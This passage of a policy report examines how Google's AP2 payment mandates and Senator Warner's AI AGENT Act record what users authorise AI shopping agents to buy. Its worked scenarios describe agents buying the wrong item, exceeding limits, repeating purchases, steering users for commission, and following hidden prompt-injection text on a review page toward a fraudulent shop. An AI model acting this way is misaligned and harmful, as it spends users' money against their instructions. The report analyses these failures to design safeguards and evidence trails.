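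A bank may likewise see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference that November. A New York enforcement attorney argued there that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Applying that rule would still require proof of the instructions, which the provider usually holds.

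### How AP2 records a permission

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 companies backed it, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins.

AP2 is built around the *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay. A program signs the mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed it and whether the text has changed since.

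The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A *payment mandate* covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means, and goes to the companies that handle the money. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online orders, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. An *open* mandate of either type sets limits for a purchase the agent has not found yet, while a *closed* one authorises one exact purchase.

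Suppose the owner of the furniture workshop wants running shoes for under $120 and will be away when the sales start. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, a purchase in her absence works roughly like this:

1. The agent turns her request into an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows her the mandates. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
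3. The agent finds some shoes, and the shop sends it a signed checkout listing the item, price and terms.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to a *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet. The credential provider checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
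6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the items against her limits.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout and takes the money. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

If she is present, the shop produces its signed checkout before she approves anything. The trusted surface shows her the exact shoes and price, and she approves the closed mandates herself. There are no open mandates, and the agent signs nothing on her behalf. This is better evidence because she approved one purchase rather than a range of possible ones. A shop can also send an agent's purchase back for her approval if it cannot tell whether the purchase fits her limits.

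OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects that safeguard to disappear, because an agent that always asks is only "a faster checkout button". If so, more disputes will depend on open mandates, where the limits matter most. The shoe buyer's might look like this:

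| Her limit | Where AP2 records it | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, from two listed models | Open checkout mandate | Shop |
| One of three listed shops | Both open mandates | Shop and credential provider |
| At most $119.99 | Open payment mandate | Credential provider |

This division protects her privacy. A shop selling the shoes for $95 doesn't have to learn that she would have paid $119.99, and the credential provider doesn't have to learn what she bought. It also means neither can catch every mistake. AP2 lets one company play several roles, which allows that company to see more.

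### Shoes under $120 in four versions

In the simplest version, the agent buys a listed pair from a listed shop for $112. The records show that somebody approved these limits in her name and that the purchase met them. If she later denies the order, the shop has good evidence against her claim, and she is probably bound because she agreed to such a purchase in advance. The records do not show whether the shoes arrived, and they do not prove who was holding the phone, though the fingerprint check makes it likely that she was.

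Now suppose she asked for waterproof shoes, but the agent listed the ordinary version of the same model. She glanced at the screen, recognised the name and approved the list. The agent buys the ordinary pair for $109. Every check passes because the shop compares the item's code with the one on the list, which is for the wrong shoes.

The signed records support the shop, which sold what the mandate allowed. They are much less useful in a dispute between the user and the agent's provider, because they show that she approved the list but not that she had asked for something else. AP2 does not require a mandate to include the user's own words, so she would need the provider's log of the conversation. Luitel recommends that providers keep the original request alongside the approved limits so that an investigator can compare them.

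If the list was right and the agent chose a pair that was not on it, the records are evidence against both the agent's provider and the shop. The shop had to compare the items with the list and should have refused the order. The credential provider could not have caught this error, because the payment mandate identifies the checkout only by its hash.

Suppose instead that the agent tries to pay $139. The credential provider must refuse and return a signed error message, so she loses nothing. If the payment goes through anyway, the records contain a $119.99 limit and a $139 payment, which is strong evidence that the credential provider failed to check. The agent's provider is also at fault, but AP2 puts the checks outside the agent because agents make such mistakes. AP2 does not specify who must refund her. That depends on her contracts, the card network's rules and the law on unauthorised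 payments.

A signed limit can also differ from what the user meant. If the shoes cost $115 and delivery costs $9, the credential provider must refuse the $124 payment, even though she may have meant the limit to cover only the shoes.

In the last version, the agent reads a review page with hidden text that recommends a dishonest shop, which takes orders and ships nothing. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) notes that prompt injection can bias an agent's choice of product in this way. If she has already signed a list of three honest shops, the credential provider should refuse the payment. The list needs to be in the payment mandate as well as the checkout mandate, because a dishonest shop will not enforce a limit against itself.

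If the agent read the page before it wrote the mandates, the dishonest shop may be on the list she approved, in which case every signature is valid. The records show who received her $89 and what the shop promised, which would help her prove fraud or non-delivery. They also show that she approved the shop, but not why the agent suggested it. To blame the person who planted the text, or a provider whose agent was too easy to fool, she would need a log of the pages the agent read.

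AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The mandates are meant to limit the damage, in this case to $119.99. That is an improvement on Grok's Bankr wallet, where one public post could send a large sum to a stranger.

However, the cap might not prevent repeat purchases. AP2 forbids the agent to use an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first was rejected. But according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the credential provider may reject a duplicate but isn't required to. If the agent's software safeguards failed and nobody else checked for duplicates, three purchases at the limit would cost her $359.97.

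### What a signature cannot show

AP2 describes its records as "non-repudiable proof of intent", which claims too much. A signature proves that somebody used a key to approve a text, but a person can approve something without understanding it, as the Citibank approvals showed. It is reasonable to infer what a buyer intended if the screen showed one pair of shoes at one price, but much less so if it showed forty product codes.

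The signature's value as evidence also depends on whose key made it. In one arrangement that AP2 allows, the user signs with a credential from an issuer other than the agent's provider, such as a bank. In the other, the provider shows her the mandate on its own trusted surface and signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but the signature is then the provider's own statement that she consented. A shop that trusts the provider can rely on it, although it is weak evidence in a dispute between her and the provider. AP2 requires the provider to keep the key out of the agent's reach, so the agent should not be able to forge her consent.

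Even a mandate that she signed and understood does not show that the agent chose well. Wagman imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman concludes that a signature cannot prove the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. A provider that earned commission from one shop could steer customers there without breaking any limit. The mandates would look the same whether the agent recommended the shop honestly, for a commission or because of hidden text.

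Wagman proposes a mandate that records priorities as well as limits, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That example could work, because a shop's signed checkout can state its returns policy. AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limit, but a checker that does not recognise one must treat it as unmet. Unusual limits would therefore block many good purchases until shops adopted them. Ordinary code also cannot reliably check a preference like "somewhere the children will enjoy".

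Wagman also argues that the companies writing these protocols are poorly suited to settle liability, because each would prefer someone else to bear the loss. AP2 is consistent with this argument. It is meant to supply evidence that payment networks can use to set their own liability rules, and it does not specify how long companies must keep that evidence or how anyone retrieves it.

### The AI AGENT Act

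Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill is pending there. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again.

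The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Warner published in June, is largely about competition. It would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to admit the agents that their customers choose. It covers personal finance services, so it could reach the largest of the banks that shut agents out in October. It might do less for Perplexity's Comet, which controls the user's browser. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill envisages a separate access point for agents and does not address agents that work through the user's browser.

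The draft defines a *custodial user agent* as software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Its provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency. The agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations and act with ordinary care. It may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. No contract can waive these duties.

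The agent must also keep "real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and give them to the user on request. Davis Wright Tremaine and Luitel describe a similar record-keeping duty in the bill as introduced. The draft's wording covers the agent's actions but does not mention the user's instructions, the pages the agent read or the options it rejected. In the dispute over waterproof shoes, such a record might show only the undisputed fact that the agent bought the ordinary pair.

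The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, would have 180 days to identify open protocols for delegation that others can verify, or to write model standards where none exist. The draft lists four subjects:

- credentials that state the limits of an agent's authority and that the user can revoke;
- ways to verify an agent's identity and registration;
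- real-time communication of a user's decision to revoke;
- auditable records of what agents do for users.

AP2 is an obvious candidate for the credentials. Fast revocation would be a useful addition, because AP2 relies heavily on open mandates expiring quickly. The mandates in its shoe-buying example expire after an hour, but someone waiting for a sale might need one that lasts for weeks.

Luitel's main criticism is that the bill would not expressly require evidence of the whole chain from the user's request to the final outcome. Luitel says this evidence would require task-specific limits, a shared reference in every company's records, and a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task. Somebody would also have to check the limits before each action, and the records would have to reveal any later tampering. The bill covers parts of this, but each company could comply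 and still keep records that an investigator could not match up.

NIST's existing work may not fill the gap soon. According to Luitel, NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity proposes starting with agents inside organisations and leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. A consumer's shopping agent comes from outside every shop it visits. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* also says of the June draft that prerequisites such as privacy and security protections were not yet in place.

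The bill also does not specify when an agent can bind its user or who bears the loss if the agent exceeds its instructions, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. Under the draft, providers must take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, but an agent's violations count against the provider only if they form "a pattern or practice". A single bad shoe purchase would probably not be enough. These omissions seem less serious than the missing chain of evidence, because courts already have rules on authority and loss but cannot apply them well without knowing what the user asked for.

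### Recording the scope without recording everything

Businesses can improve their records without waiting for Congress. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law firm Goodwin advises providers and merchants to specify the type of transaction, amount, permitted merchants and timing, as well as how much discretion the agent has over anything the user did not mention.

Many of the disputes will arise over the agent's use of discretion. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight matching every stated preference, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. No list of preferences covers every such case, so an instruction about when the agent should stop and ask may be more useful than a longer list.

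Goodwin says the record should establish what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and that a ticked box is not enough. Visa requires providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and preserve the records, though a provider that follows these rules can still face a claim from its own customer. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover logging and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers.

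For the furniture maker, this would mean turning its written policy into a signed, dated record that the payment software can check. The agent could pay only listed suppliers, only up to $10,000 and only against a delivery note, and would refer everything else to the finance manager. The software could then have stopped the timber prepayment, because nothing had been delivered. The record would also show that the company had never approved the contractor's $100,000 limit.

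The most useful logs are also the most intrusive. To find out whether hidden text influenced a purchase, an investigator needs to know what the agent read and what the user told it, and people will tell agents about illnesses, debts and divorces. AP2 limits what each company sees. If the shoe buyer lists three shops, the agent need not tell the shop it chooses about the other two. In a dispute, investigators can use the shared hash to join the checkout and payment records. Luitel warns that even a random task number can let companies link a person's activities, and recommends making it short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

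Warner's draft forbids agents to use a customer's data for advertising or profiling, and allows for users telling an agent to delete its records. Deletion protects privacy but can destroy evidence. A customer who deletes the log may later be unable to prove that the agent ignored an instruction. A dishonest customer could delete the request that authorised a purchase and then deny having made the request, although under AP2 the shop could still produce its copy of the mandate.

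One compromise would be for the provider to encrypt the full log and keep it for as long as the customer can dispute the purchase, while the shop and the payment companies keep only its hash. In a dispute, the provider would decrypt the log, and the hash would show whether anyone had altered it since the purchase. The hash would not help if the provider had recorded the conversation wrongly, so the customer should get her own copy of the log when she approves the mandate.
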